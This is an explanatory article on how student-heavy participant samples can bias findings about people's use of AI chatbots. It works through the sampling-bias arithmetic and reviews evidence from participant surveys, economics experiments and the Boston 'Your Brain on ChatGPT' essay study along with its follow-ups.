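# Student-heavy samples in studies of AI tool use, and how far their findings generalise

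## Who takes part in studies of AI tools, and how a student sample can mislead

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people use such a model through a chat window. Researchers in computer science, psychology, education and medicine now run experiments on their use, testing, for example, whether they help people write better essays or finish programming tasks sooner. Many of the participants are students, because universities have plenty of volunteers who can spare an hour, live near the laboratory and cost little. The conclusions usually concern a wider group, such as office workers, patients or "users" in general.

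One ordinary example is a study of MindFeed, a journaling tool that turns a person's old social media posts into prompts for reflection. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Each participant kept a journal on two consecutive days, once in the traditional way and once with the AI tool, and the researchers compared how deeply people reflected. Between 11 and 25 people took part, all aged 18 to 25. Suppose they were all students at the researchers' own university, which would not be unusual in this field.

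The *target population* is the group of people a study's conclusion is about. For a journaling tool such as MindFeed, that is presumably anyone who might want to keep a journal, including retired people and night-shift workers. A *convenience sample* is a group chosen because its members were easy to reach. The standard example is students at the researchers' own university. A sample is *student-heavy* if students make up a much larger share of it than of the target population. The *average effect* is the mean difference that access to the AI tool makes across a group of people, here the extra depth of reflection with MindFeed. *External validity* is how far such a finding holds for other people, tasks, tools and settings. A *moderator* is a characteristic that the size or direction of the effect depends on. If MindFeed helped people with years of posts but not people who hardly post, the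 amount of posting would be a moderator.

*Sampling bias* is the error in an estimate that arises because the sample's make-up differs from the population's in ways that affect the result. A sample can differ greatly from the population in other ways and still give an accurate estimate.

Every participant in the MindFeed experiment tried both ways of journaling, so a difference between the two days cannot come from a difference between two sets of people. Random assignment serves the same purpose in experiments where each person sees only one condition. Both designs make the comparison sound for the participants, but neither shows whether other people would respond the same way.

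### The arithmetic of a lopsided sample

Divide the target population into groups, for instance students and everyone else. Write s for a group's share of the sample, p for its share of the population, and t for the average effect of the tool in that group. The average that the researchers observe is the sum of s × t over the groups. The average they want is the sum of p × t. Subtract, and the error is

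bias = Σ (s − p) × t

In a hypothetical case, an AI tool raises students' scores on a 100-point test by 12 points and everyone else's by 2. Students make up 10% of the population but 90% of the sample.

| Group | Share of sample (s) | Share of population (p) | Gain in points (t) | (s − p) × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12 | +9.6 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 8.0 |

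The researchers find an average of 11 points (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2), but the true average is 3 points (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2). Their answer is nearly four times the true average, even though they ran the experiment correctly.

With only two groups, the bias is the excess share of students (0.8) times the difference between the two groups' gains (10 points), so it is zero if either factor is zero. If the tool adds 5 points for students and 5 points for everyone else, the bias is 0.8 × (5 − 5) = 0, however many students are in the sample. A student-heavy sample alone therefore doesn't show that a study's result is biased. A critic also has to give some reason to think that the effect differs between the groups.

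The same reasoning shows that, with many groups, the bias is at most half the sum of the absolute gaps between s and p, multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest group effects. If no group gains more than 3 points above any other, a sample as lopsided as the one in the table is off by at most 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points.

Recruiting more people of the same kind does not correct this error. Suppose individual gains vary around their average with a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers would find an average gain of 11 points, give or take about 6, with 25 participants and give or take 0.6 with 2,500. The larger study would look more trustworthy, but its estimate would be just as wrong for the wider population.

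Reweighting cannot correct a sample made up entirely of students, because the sample contains no data on anyone else. It counts under-represented participants more heavily until the sample's make-up matches the population's, so it needs at least some of those participants. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*, meaning that every kind of person in the target population has to appear in the sample.

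### Wrong level, wrong size, wrong direction

People who object to student samples often have different errors in mind, and the errors need different evidence.

An error of level is a wrong estimate of how well people do or how much they use a tool, rather than of a difference between groups or conditions. If students score 70 on a test without help, everyone else scores 50, and the tool adds 5 points to everyone's score, the average in a sample that is 90% students rises from 68 to 73. In a population that is 10% students, it rises from 52 to 57. Using the sample to estimate the population's average score with the tool gives a figure 16 points too high, but the estimated gain of 5 points is correct.

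Two cautions apply to that reassuring result. First, scores have a ceiling. Somebody who already has 97 out of 100 cannot gain 5 points, so a difference in starting level can itself produce a difference in effect. Second, whether the effect is the same in both groups depends on the measure. A gain of five points is a 7% improvement for a student at 70 but a 10% improvement for somebody at 50.

The tool does help, but the sample exaggerates the benefit, showing a gain of 11 points instead of 3. This matters most to someone weighing the benefit against a price, such as an employer buying licences.

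It is worse when a sample gets the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose students gain 6 points from using a chatbot and everyone else loses 4, perhaps because students are quicker to notice when it is wrong and other people copy its mistakes. A sample that is 90% students shows an average gain of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 points, while a population that is 10% students loses an average of 3. In this invented case, any sample with more than 40% students would make a harmful tool look helpful.

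Asking students and non-students the same survey question can show whether a student sample misstates the level of something, such as how often people use AI tools. Checking whether it misstates the size or direction of an effect requires running the experiment in both groups.

### How often the participants are students

The reviews that bear on this question counted different things, and none of them yields one clean percentage for students.

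The broadest review of who takes part in technology studies covers work from before the current AI chatbots. In *Who is in the sample?*, Salminen et al. (2022) examined 725 user studies of information technology, published from 2013 to 2021, and checked whether the participants were real users, meaning likely members of the target population, or stand-ins. The median study had 23 participants. In 422 of the studies, the researchers tested something for a specific group, such as an application for nurses, and 178 of those used stand-ins. Students were the most common stand-ins, used in 124 studies, or 29% of the 422. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, came next with 42.

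That figure leaves out many students. The remaining 303 studies tested something for the general public, and Salminen et al. counted anyone who took part in them as a real user. Twenty undergraduates trying out a new search page count as real users by this rule, but they are a small and unusual group among the people who search. Students who tested software made for students count as real users too. The 124 studies, 17% of the whole collection, are therefore best read as a minimum for how often students made up the sample.

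*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined the education and country of participants in studies published at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic, the kind of society from which most study participants come. Of the 2,768 CHI papers with human participants from 2016 to 2020, only 667 described education in enough detail to code. About 70% of participants in those papers were at university or had completed a university education, while the average person in the world has 8.4 years of schooling. The 70% combines current students with graduates of any age, and it leaves out three quarters of the papers. It is also calculated across 149,068 pooled individuals, so a few very large online studies can change it substantially.

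For LLMs, programming is the best-documented field. Etsenake and Nagappan (2024), in *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic*, surveyed 88 papers in which people program with an LLM and sorted them by where the participants came from. Counting the entries in their table gives 53 papers with academic participants, 19 with participants from industry and 11 with a mixture. The other five papers are missing from the table. Papers with only academic participants make up 64% of the 83 listed, but this category includes graduate students and possibly professors. It also includes experience reports, in which researchers describe their own attempts to program with an LLM, and which Etsenake and Nagappan treated as single-user studies. The share of ordinary student experiments must therefore be somewhat lower than 64%.

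The newest count comes from a review by Liu and colleagues, which includes MindFeed and covers 45 studies of LLM tools that help people track and reflect on their own emotions. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2026. Participants were aged 18 to 25 in 17 studies and 18 to 40 in another 16. One study involved adolescents, one involved two people over 60 with a mean age of 85, and ten did not report ages. So 34 of the 35 studies that gave ages had nobody over 40. Most samples were small, with 25 people or fewer in 27 of the 45 studies.

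Liu and colleagues use the term "campus bubble" for recruitment that mostly stayed among university students, staff and faculty. They give no count of the student samples. They argue that campus participants have better digital skills, more mental flexibility and more practice with LLMs than most people. Such participants can work around a clumsy interface, phrase a request well and cope when the model makes something up. A tool that works for them may fail for a manual worker or a pensioner, who lacks those advantages.

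This is plausible, but the 45 studies cannot test it, since nearly all of them recruited inside the bubble. In the formula's terms, Liu and colleagues showed that s is far from p and gave reasons why t might differ. But someone who seldom puts feelings into words may gain more from a tool that asks good questions than a psychology student who does so every week. If so, campus samples would understate the tools' benefits.

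### Traits that could change the effect

The effect of an AI tool might depend on traits that come with being a student, rather than on student status itself. The plausible ones are age, education, familiarity with AI, and skill at the task.

There are good figures on age and familiarity with AI, at least for the United States, because Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveys a *probability sample*. This is a sample drawn at random from a list covering the population, so that everyone's chance of selection is known. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel members by writing to random addresses from the Postal Service's files and inviting the adult in the household whose birthday comes next. Many AI studies instead use an *online panel*, a pool of people who have signed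 themselves up with a company such as Prolific to take paid studies. Researchers often draw a *quota sample* from such a pool, recruiting people until the sample's shares of age, sex or other groups match the population's.

A randomly selected sample can still be unrepresentative. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who refused or dropped out along the way, is 3%, and Pew weights the answers to align the sample with census and other benchmarks. Weighting makes the estimates somewhat less precise. For example, the 127 respondents who had heard nothing about AI have an *effective sample size* of 97, meaning they give the same precision as 97 equally weighted people.

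However, chatbot use differs greatly by age. The table shows percentages of US adults from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), which draws on the same survey.

| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Extremely or very confident in using one | Have heard a lot about chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66 | 31 | 31 | 66 |
| 30–49 | 61 | 34 | 23 | 52 |
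| 50–64 | 42 | 19 | 12 | 35 |
| 65 and over | 23 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| All adults | 49 | 24 | 18 | 44 |

Not everyone under 30 is a student, so the table is only a rough guide to how students compare with other adults. People in their thirties and forties are about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots, and just as likely to use them every day, though they are somewhat less confident. The figures drop sharply after 50. A student-heavy sample may therefore be a tolerable stand-in for working-age adults in familiarity with chatbots, but a poor one for pensioners.

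The age gap in ChatGPT use also changes over time. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 33% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT in 2023, against 21% of those aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those over 65. By 2026 the figures were 61%, 55% and 19%, though Pew changed the question that year to ask about several chatbots at once, so they are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The youngest adults' lead over the next group has halved, from 12 points to 6, while their lead over the oldest has grown from 29 points to 42. A researcher who worried in 2023 that the students in an experiment knew ChatGPT better than other workers did might worry less today.

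Education is harder to assess. Gottfried and colleagues break chatbot use down by income, and find that 41% of lower-income adults, 49% of middle-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots. The figures for education are second-hand. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 analysis by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which found that 57% of US adults, and 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. Undergraduates are hard to place in this comparison because they have not yet finished their degrees, so a survey that sorts people by completed degrees would count them among the less educated.

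These figures show that students probably differ from older and poorer adults in how well they know AI tools, but not that familiarity changes what a tool does for someone. Practised users may get more out of a chatbot because they know what to ask, or they may gain less in an experiment because they have already learned elsewhere what the tool could teach them.

Skill at the task is the trait for which it is hardest to guess whether a student sample will overstate or understate a tool's effect. Beginners have more room to improve than experts but are worse at spotting the model's mistakes. Programming studies could have settled much of this but mostly have not. Etsenake and Nagappan found 27 studies that mixed participants of different expertise and never examined whether expertise affected performance. The studies also defined experts differently, based on knowledge of a programming language,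 experience with the particular task, or both. Students are beginners at professional software work but well practised at essays and exams, so the same undergraduates can be low-skilled in one experiment and highly skilled in another.

How far a student sample misleads also depends on the population a study is about. About half of US adults never use chatbots, and most of them told Pew they were unlikely to start in the coming year. Current chatbot users are younger than the country as a whole, so a student sample is closer to them. But if a study is about what would happen when an employer or a health service gives everyone a chatbot, p includes the non-users too, and they may have the most unusual t.

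### When students are the population in question

Students are the right participants for some questions. Of the 88 programming papers, 17 aimed to test or improve learning, and a study of whether an AI tutor helps people in an introductory course should recruit people in an introductory course. Some of the 53 "academic" papers therefore used suitable participants. In the review by Liu and colleagues, one team recruited university students under severe academic stress to test a chatbot that assesses such stress. Another tested a tool for people with a history of childhood trauma on 43 college students who had such a history. The first sample fully matches the target population, but the second matches only partly, because the students belong to the target population but aren't typical of it.

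Salminen et al. distinguish stand-ins from real users by how likely participants are to belong to the group the system is meant for. Students evaluating a system for experienced doctors are stand-ins, but medical students about to graduate might count as real users. Salminen et al. also accept stand-ins for pilot and exploratory work. Where real users are scarce, they suggest running the study twice, for example with 200 stand-ins and then with 30 real users as a check.

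This check is useful but coarse. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, comparing 200 students with 30 real users reliably detects a difference in effect only if it is well above 6 points. The check would probably have detected the difference for the invented tool that gave students 12 points and others 2, but it would usually miss a difference of 4 points.

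Even a study about students can mislead, because its participants tend to come from one university, often from one course, while "students" in the conclusion may mean students anywhere. Of the 1,076 CHI papers for which Linxen and colleagues could establish the participants' country, 81% drew participants from the same country as at least one author's institution, and 73% of all the samples were Western. The five years of papers included no participants from 102 of the world's 195 countries. A finding about how undergraduates in Seattle or Basel study with a chatbot may not hold for undergraduates in Lagos.

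## The same tasks given to students, online workers and a national sample

The most direct test of whether students respond differently from other people comes from economics, and AI played no part in it.

Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave a set of decision tasks, with real money at stake, to undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a small and highly selective science university. In spring 2015, 819 of roughly 900 students took part, so the results do not depend on which students like to volunteer. They gave the same tasks to 1,000 people recruited through a survey company to represent the United States, and to 995 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdworking website. They also surveyed a couple of hundred students at the University of British Columbia, in case Caltech's were too unusual.

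Participants decided how many of their tokens to stake on a risky project and how many to give to a stranger. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better individually by not cooperating. They also reported coin flips, which gave them a chance to lie, and solved reasoning puzzles.

### Different averages, similar patterns

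The groups' averages differed, sometimes by a lot. In the *Online Appendix for "Testing the Waters"*, Caltech students staked an average of 59 of 100 tokens on the first risky project, and MTurk workers staked 44. On the second project, the averages were 143 and 98 out of 200. The gap isn't explained by Caltech having more men and a different racial mix from the country as a whole, since the students' average on the first project is 57 when reweighted by gender and 64 when reweighted by race. Pay doesn't seem to explain it either, since halving the MTurk workers' pay in a 2019 repeat of the survey hardly changed their answers.

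According to the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), a summary with interviews, both groups of students scored higher on the cognitive tasks and behaved more like the self-interested, calculating person assumed in economic theory. Snowberg and Yariv conclude that student behaviour can serve as a bound, marking one end of the range of other people's behaviour. Whether a bound is enough depends on the question. Snowberg told the American Economic Association that students favour the present over the future less than others do, and that this difference matters if a policy depends on the exact rate but not if it only requires that people have this preference.

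The relationships between behaviours were more similar across the samples than the averages were. For example, people who gave more to a stranger were less likely to play selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma in all three main samples. The appendix compares 55 pairs of measures and shows whether each correlation is positive, negative or not statistically significant in each sample. A count of these entries shows that all three samples match in 25 pairs, two of the three match in 29, and all three differ in one. Only two pairs have significant correlations with opposite signs. In one of them, better reasoners were less confident in the national and MTurk samples but more confident at Caltech.

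The three populations matched in 25 of 55 pairs, compared with an average of 37 when Snowberg and Yariv repeatedly split MTurk workers at random into three groups. The comparison is rough because they used a looser threshold for significance in the random splits. It suggests that the three populations do differ somewhat, though mostly in whether a correlation is strong enough to detect and rarely in its direction.

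The non-students also gave noisier answers. Snowberg and Yariv measured noise by asking for the same thing twice in slightly different forms and comparing the answers. Even at Caltech, noise accounted for 43% of the variance in the risky-project answers and 15% in giving to a stranger, and it was higher in the other two samples. If noise rises from 25% to 50% of the variance while the real differences between people stay the same, the total variance grows by half, and a researcher needs 50% more participants for the same precision.

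Noise can also look like a difference between populations. If a fifth of online workers click at random, a true effect of 5 points shows up as 4. The amount of noise varies between websites. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, found that noise on Prolific was close to the level among laboratory participants, while MTurk was noisier.

Students who volunteer for experiments resembled those who don't. Of the 819 Caltech students, 350 had taken part in laboratory studies, and they staked slightly less on the first risky project than the whole group did (55 tokens against 59). In another check, 96 students repeated the survey in the laboratory, and their answers were virtually the same as online.

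The national sample was unusually well educated, with 47% holding at least a bachelor's degree compared with about a third of American adults, so the true gap between Caltech students and the country may be wider. The more important limit for AI research is that Snowberg and Yariv compared behaviours, not the effect of giving people something new. Two groups can show the same correlation between risk-taking and generosity and still gain very different amounts from a chatbot.

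### Do effects differ between populations?

An older study gives more reason to doubt student samples. Peterson (2001), in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) to compare students with other adults on 65 behavioural and psychological relationships. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Random is That?*, nearly one in five relationships pointed in different directions for the two groups, and in 29% the effect in one group was at least twice as large as in the other. Peterson found no systematic pattern in the differences, so researchers cannot correct a student result by scaling it up or down.

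Chance is unlikely to explain most of this, since each relationship was based on an average of more than 5,000 people. But the student results and the adult results came from different studies, which presumably used different tasks, questionnaires and procedures. Peterson's comparison therefore mixes the effect of the type of participant with the effect of the study methods.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 pairs of identical experiments. In each pair, one experiment used a national sample, mostly drawn by probability methods, and the other used MTurk workers. These were survey experiments, in which people read different versions of a text and then answer questions, usually about their attitudes. Earlier work had found similar average effects in such pairs. Coppock and colleagues asked whether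 this was because the treatment affects everyone about equally, or because it affects people differently in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk.

To find out, they estimated the effect separately in 16 subgroups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The national and MTurk estimates differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. The decisive test compared subgroups within each experiment. If some groups responded more strongly than others, those with large effects in the national sample should also have had large effects on MTurk, but mostly they didn't. The subgroup effects clustered tightly around each experiment's average, which points to the first explanation. In the bias formula, t was nearly the same for everyone, so the difference between s and p hardly mattered.

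The result offers only indirect reassurance about student samples, because MTurk workers are not students. The age categories are also broad, and the youngest includes both a 19-year-old undergraduate and a 39-year-old. Many subgroups were too small to reveal modest differences. In their 2026 *Errata*, the researchers explain that the analyses used 69,599 observations, not the 101,745 responses mentioned in the article, though the estimates are unchanged.

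How much do populations matter compared with a researcher's other choices? Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalysed projects that varied one thing at a time: the population, the design of the experiment, or the statistical analysis. For each they calculated a heterogeneity factor,

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

where σ² is the variance that comes from studying a limited number of people and τ² is the variance of the true effect from one population, design or analysis to another. H is the number by which a study's standard error has to be multiplied to allow for that variation. If H is 1, the choice makes no difference, and if it is 2, the uncertainty doubles.

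| What varied | Number of estimates | Median H | Range of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00–3.91 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92–10.44 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72–12.69 |

Changing the population typically widened the uncertainty by 8%, while changing the design more than tripled it. Because H also depends on how many people each study had, the absolute figures are a useful check. Where the effects were on a common scale, the median τ was 0.06 standard deviations across populations and 0.23 across designs. These results make it more plausible that differences in procedure explain many of Peterson's discrepancies. They also suggest that a researcher with money for a second AI experiment might learn more by changing the task than by changing the population.

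But Holzmeister and colleagues caution that projects varying the population mostly compared university students in one Western country with university students in another. These projects show that students in Ohio are a good guide to students in the Netherlands, but they provide little evidence about warehouse workers or pensioners in either place. Many of the effects were also close to zero, so they had little room to vary between populations.

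### Druckman and Kam's defence

The political scientists James Druckman and Cindy Kam set out the best-known defence of student samples in *Students as Experimental Participants* (2011). If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, any sample will reveal it. If the effect depends on some trait, students can still reveal it if they vary enough on that trait. Researchers can then estimate the effect at each level of the trait and calculate what it would be in a population with a different mix. Student samples mislead only when the effect depends on a trait that hardly varies among students.

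Suppose a writing assistant adds 12 points for people who have used chatbots before and 2 for those who haven't. In a sample of 200 students, half of them experienced, the average gain is 7 points. In a population where only 10% are experienced, it would be 3. Reporting only the 7-point average would mislead readers, but a researcher who compares the two groups can work out the 3-point average. The comparison becomes much less precise as one group gets smaller. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 10-point difference between the groups can be estimated to within about 4 points when the sample is split evenly, but only to within about 10 when ten of the 200 students are inexperienced. It cannot be estimated if every student is experienced.

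Sometimes non-students vary too little to show what an effect depends on. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which judges in Arizona set bond for a prostitute, some after a reminder of their own death. The reminded judges set an average of $450, the others $50. Students who did the same task also set higher bonds after the reminder, but the amount depended on whether they disapproved of prostitution, and students varied more than judges in that view. The theory behind the experiment has fared badly in later replications, but the reasoning about samples still holds, since a study of judges alone would probably have missed this moderator.

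Basil similarly argues in *Student Samples in Research* that student samples are a poor basis for describing how the whole population behaves, but are more defensible for testing a mechanism when theory gives no reason to expect it to vary between people.

### Skill, age and familiarity

Some traits that might change the effect of an AI tool do not meet Druckman and Kam's condition. Age is one, because nearly all undergraduates are between 18 and 25, so student samples include almost no older adults. But if age matters only because older people know chatbots less well, researchers could measure familiarity with chatbots instead.

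Familiarity may well meet the condition, since Pew found many daily users and many non-users among Americans under 30, and students may be similar. Researchers still have to record each participant's experience. They also have to assume that a 20-year-old who avoids chatbots, perhaps on principle, responds like a 70-year-old who has never tried one, which seems doubtful.

Skill only partly meets the condition. Students differ widely in how well they write, so an essay experiment can show whether weak writers gain more than strong ones. But almost no undergraduates have spent fifteen years drafting contracts or maintaining a bank's software. If experts gain less from AI, or do worse with it, researchers using a student sample could infer this only tentatively, by extrapolating a trend among beginners far beyond their level of skill.

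This is also why the reassuring evidence from survey experiments may not carry over to AI tool use. In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group reads the same paragraph. Coppock and colleagues deliberately kept the treatment, outcome and setting constant and varied only the participants. When the treatment is access to a chatbot, what participants receive depends on what they ask for, how much of the answer they use and whether they notice its mistakes, all of which take skill.

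Suppose a chatbot raises a person's score by 10 points on each part of a task where they use it well. Students who use it well on 80% of the task gain 8 points overall, and office workers who do so on 30% gain 3. Access to the chatbot therefore helps the students more, even though using it well helps both groups equally.

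## Essay writing with ChatGPT: the Boston student experiment and its wider reading

One of the most widely reported experiments on chatbots and thinking had 54 participants, all from universities around Boston. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) compared people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Nataliya Kosmyna, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, led the work, and the team posted the paper online in June 2025, before peer review.

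According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities. Fifty-four of them, in groups of 18, wrote three essays each. They had 20 minutes per essay to answer a question from the SAT, the US college admissions test, such as whether we should always think before we speak. The ChatGPT group could use only ChatGPT, and the search group used Google without its AI answers. Everyone wore a cap of electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage changes caused by brain activity. From these recordings the team estimated connectivity, which is how much activity in one brain region influences activity in another.

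Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which they wrote again on a topic they had already written about. Those who had used ChatGPT now had no tool, and those who had written unaided now had ChatGPT. The search group had no fourth session.

Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users were the worst at quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier, and they felt the least ownership of them. Their essays resembled one another, and Kosmyna and colleagues report that by the third session most of the group were copying and pasting with little editing. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had practised without tools. The team called the suspected harm "cognitive debt", on the idea that the effort a chatbot saves people now leaves them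 worse off later.

Only the fourth session bears on lasting harm, and its result is milder than the term "cognitive debt" suggests. According to the summary by Kosmyna and colleagues, the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity was higher than the unaided group's in its first session but lower than that group's in its third. The former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, while the unaided group in its third session was writing its third. Lack of practice would explain the gap as well as damage from ChatGPT would.

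Kosmyna told Scientific American that a few dozen participants over a short time could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term, or how the brain responds to other tasks done with AI. She added that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, since it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload. According to *MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the team also warned against extending the results to other language models. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) wrote in their public *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* that they expected further studies with different populations and tasks.

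### From 54 participants to everyone who uses ChatGPT

Much of the coverage dropped these limits. Within a day, one Twitter thread about the paper had about 17 million impressions, according to The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, a newsletter article rejecting the claim that ChatGPT cuts "our brain connectivity" by 47%. In TIME magazine, Chow (2025) reported the number and ages of the participants accurately, but under a headline about thinking in general, *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*. The team measured brain signals, memory for the essay, feelings of ownership and the text itself, none of which tests critical thinking. Mello (2025), in *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time*, described harm to users' cognitive abilities from prolonged use of ChatGPT. Transformer, in *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, recalled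 headlines that ChatGPT was "making you dumber".

In Tech & Learning's *Your Brain On ChatGPT*, Kosmyna said the team "didn't find any brain rot". She and Hauptmann asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "harm" and "damage".

The journalists had some excuse, because the paper's abstract describes a "likely decrease in learning skills" and ends with the claim that LLM users "consistently underperformed" over four months. Kosmyna also went beyond her sample, whose youngest participants were 18. She told Chow that developing brains were at the highest risk, and that she had released the paper early for fear that some policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten". Her worry about small children may be well founded, but the experiment provides no evidence on it. In September 2025 she told WBUR's *Using ChatGPT as a homework tool?* (2025) that she planned larger studies with younger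 students and with adults.

The wider reading also appears in research papers. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on programming with AI, defines cognitive debt as an erosion of recall, comprehension and ownership that builds up when an AI works "on a person's behalf". It cites the Boston experiment as a demonstration, which extends a finding about students to people in general. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) is more careful, giving both the 54 participants and the 18 who returned. But the later work on individuals' cognitive debt that it lists also relies on students, including a survey of 299 of them and an analysis of 621 student diaries.

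### Sample size and sample make-up

In January 2026 four psychologists and epidemiologists in Vienna and Dresden published a detailed critique, *Commentary on Kosmyna* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026). They object first to the number of participants. They calculated that an experiment with three groups and four measurements needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

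For the more usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, the same calculation gives about 100 people. With 54, the chance is roughly even, and the fourth session, with 18 people, had a much lower chance. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach statistical significance. Some of the paper's comparisons between essay topics rest on two to four essays per group.

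Recruiting another 105 students from the same five universities would answer the objection that the sample is too small, but the steadier estimates would still describe only students in Boston. The Algorithmic Bridge lists small size and homogeneity as separate limits of the sample, since people around MIT are mostly young, American, well off and highly educated. Stanković and colleagues ask for "larger and more diverse samples" in their closing lines, but do not say which people are missing or why they might respond differently.

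The results might differ for other adults. Students write essays regularly, so the unaided condition was familiar work for them. Someone who last wrote an essay thirty years ago might find it far harder, and might gain more from ChatGPT or hand over more of the task. Brain connectivity would likely still fall in older people when a machine does the writing, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to other adults better than its size.

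Most of the critique by Stanković and colleagues concerns the study's analysis, reporting and measures, which a larger or more varied sample would not fix. The study counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. By that count, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the unaided group in one frequency band. The paper's results and discussion sections also give conflicting accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. And reciting a sentence word for word is a poor measure of learning, particularly when ChatGPT wrote the sentence.

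### Later experiments with students

The most informative follow-up also used students, but its findings point in the opposite direction. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates into computer labs at Middlebury, a small, selective college in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, also without help.

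| Outcome | First session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score without AI access | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Gain in test score from AI access | 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) | 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) |
| Gain in essay quality from AI access | 0.34 standard deviations | 0.24 standard deviations |

The essay gain in the first session may partly reflect text that the AI wrote. The students did the other work alone, so AI-written text cannot explain those gains, but they are modest. The first test had five questions, so the 7.2-point gain was about a third of a question. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If access helped only them, the gain per user was about 10 points.

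The Boston and Middlebury studies therefore differ on whether writing with AI leaves people worse off afterwards, and on whether it makes essays more alike, since Contractor and Reyes found no such tendency. Both samples consisted of students at universities in the north-eastern United States, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain the differences. The tasks are a better explanation. An SAT question asks for an opinion, which ChatGPT can supply whole, and the Boston group had no other source. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and pass a test, and they could also read an introductory text and search the web. Among those with access to ChatGPT, 56% asked it to explain a concept, the most common request, while 29% asked it to draft text. These results fit well with Holzmeister and colleagues' finding that changes in study design usually matter more than changes of population.

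How the students used the tool seems to have mattered as well. Contractor and Reyes used the ChatGPT logs to class 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later. That group probably had only about seven people, and they chose their own way of working, so they may already have differed from the rest in motivation or ability. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the Boston result comes from delegating the writing.

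It also suggests why one university's students may be a poor guide to another's. Suppose students who use a chatbot as a tutor are 5 points ahead a week later, and students who have it write for them gain nothing. With the same tool, the average gain would be 4.5 points at a college where 10% of users delegate their writing and 2 points at one where 60% do.

Student samples differ from one another in ways that could shift this balance. For *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) accepted only University of Minnesota students with native-level English, and 71% of their 24 participants rated themselves as strong writers. Some participants in the Boston study used ChatGPT to translate. Christenson and colleagues say future work should study learners of English, who may rely on chatbots more.

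Christenson and colleagues gave eight students no AI, eight a chatbot limited to three short answers, and eight unlimited access. Grades were nearly identical, at 88.7%, 88.4% and 89.4%. Students with unlimited access spent longer on the essay than those without AI (30 minutes against 22), which doesn't fit the idea that people use chatbots to avoid effort. The result on ownership leans towards Boston's. When asked whether they would submit the essay as their own independent work, five of the eight students with limited access said yes (62.5%), against two of the eight with unlimited access (25%). Christenson and colleagues write that perceptions of authorship "diverged sharply", but in groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

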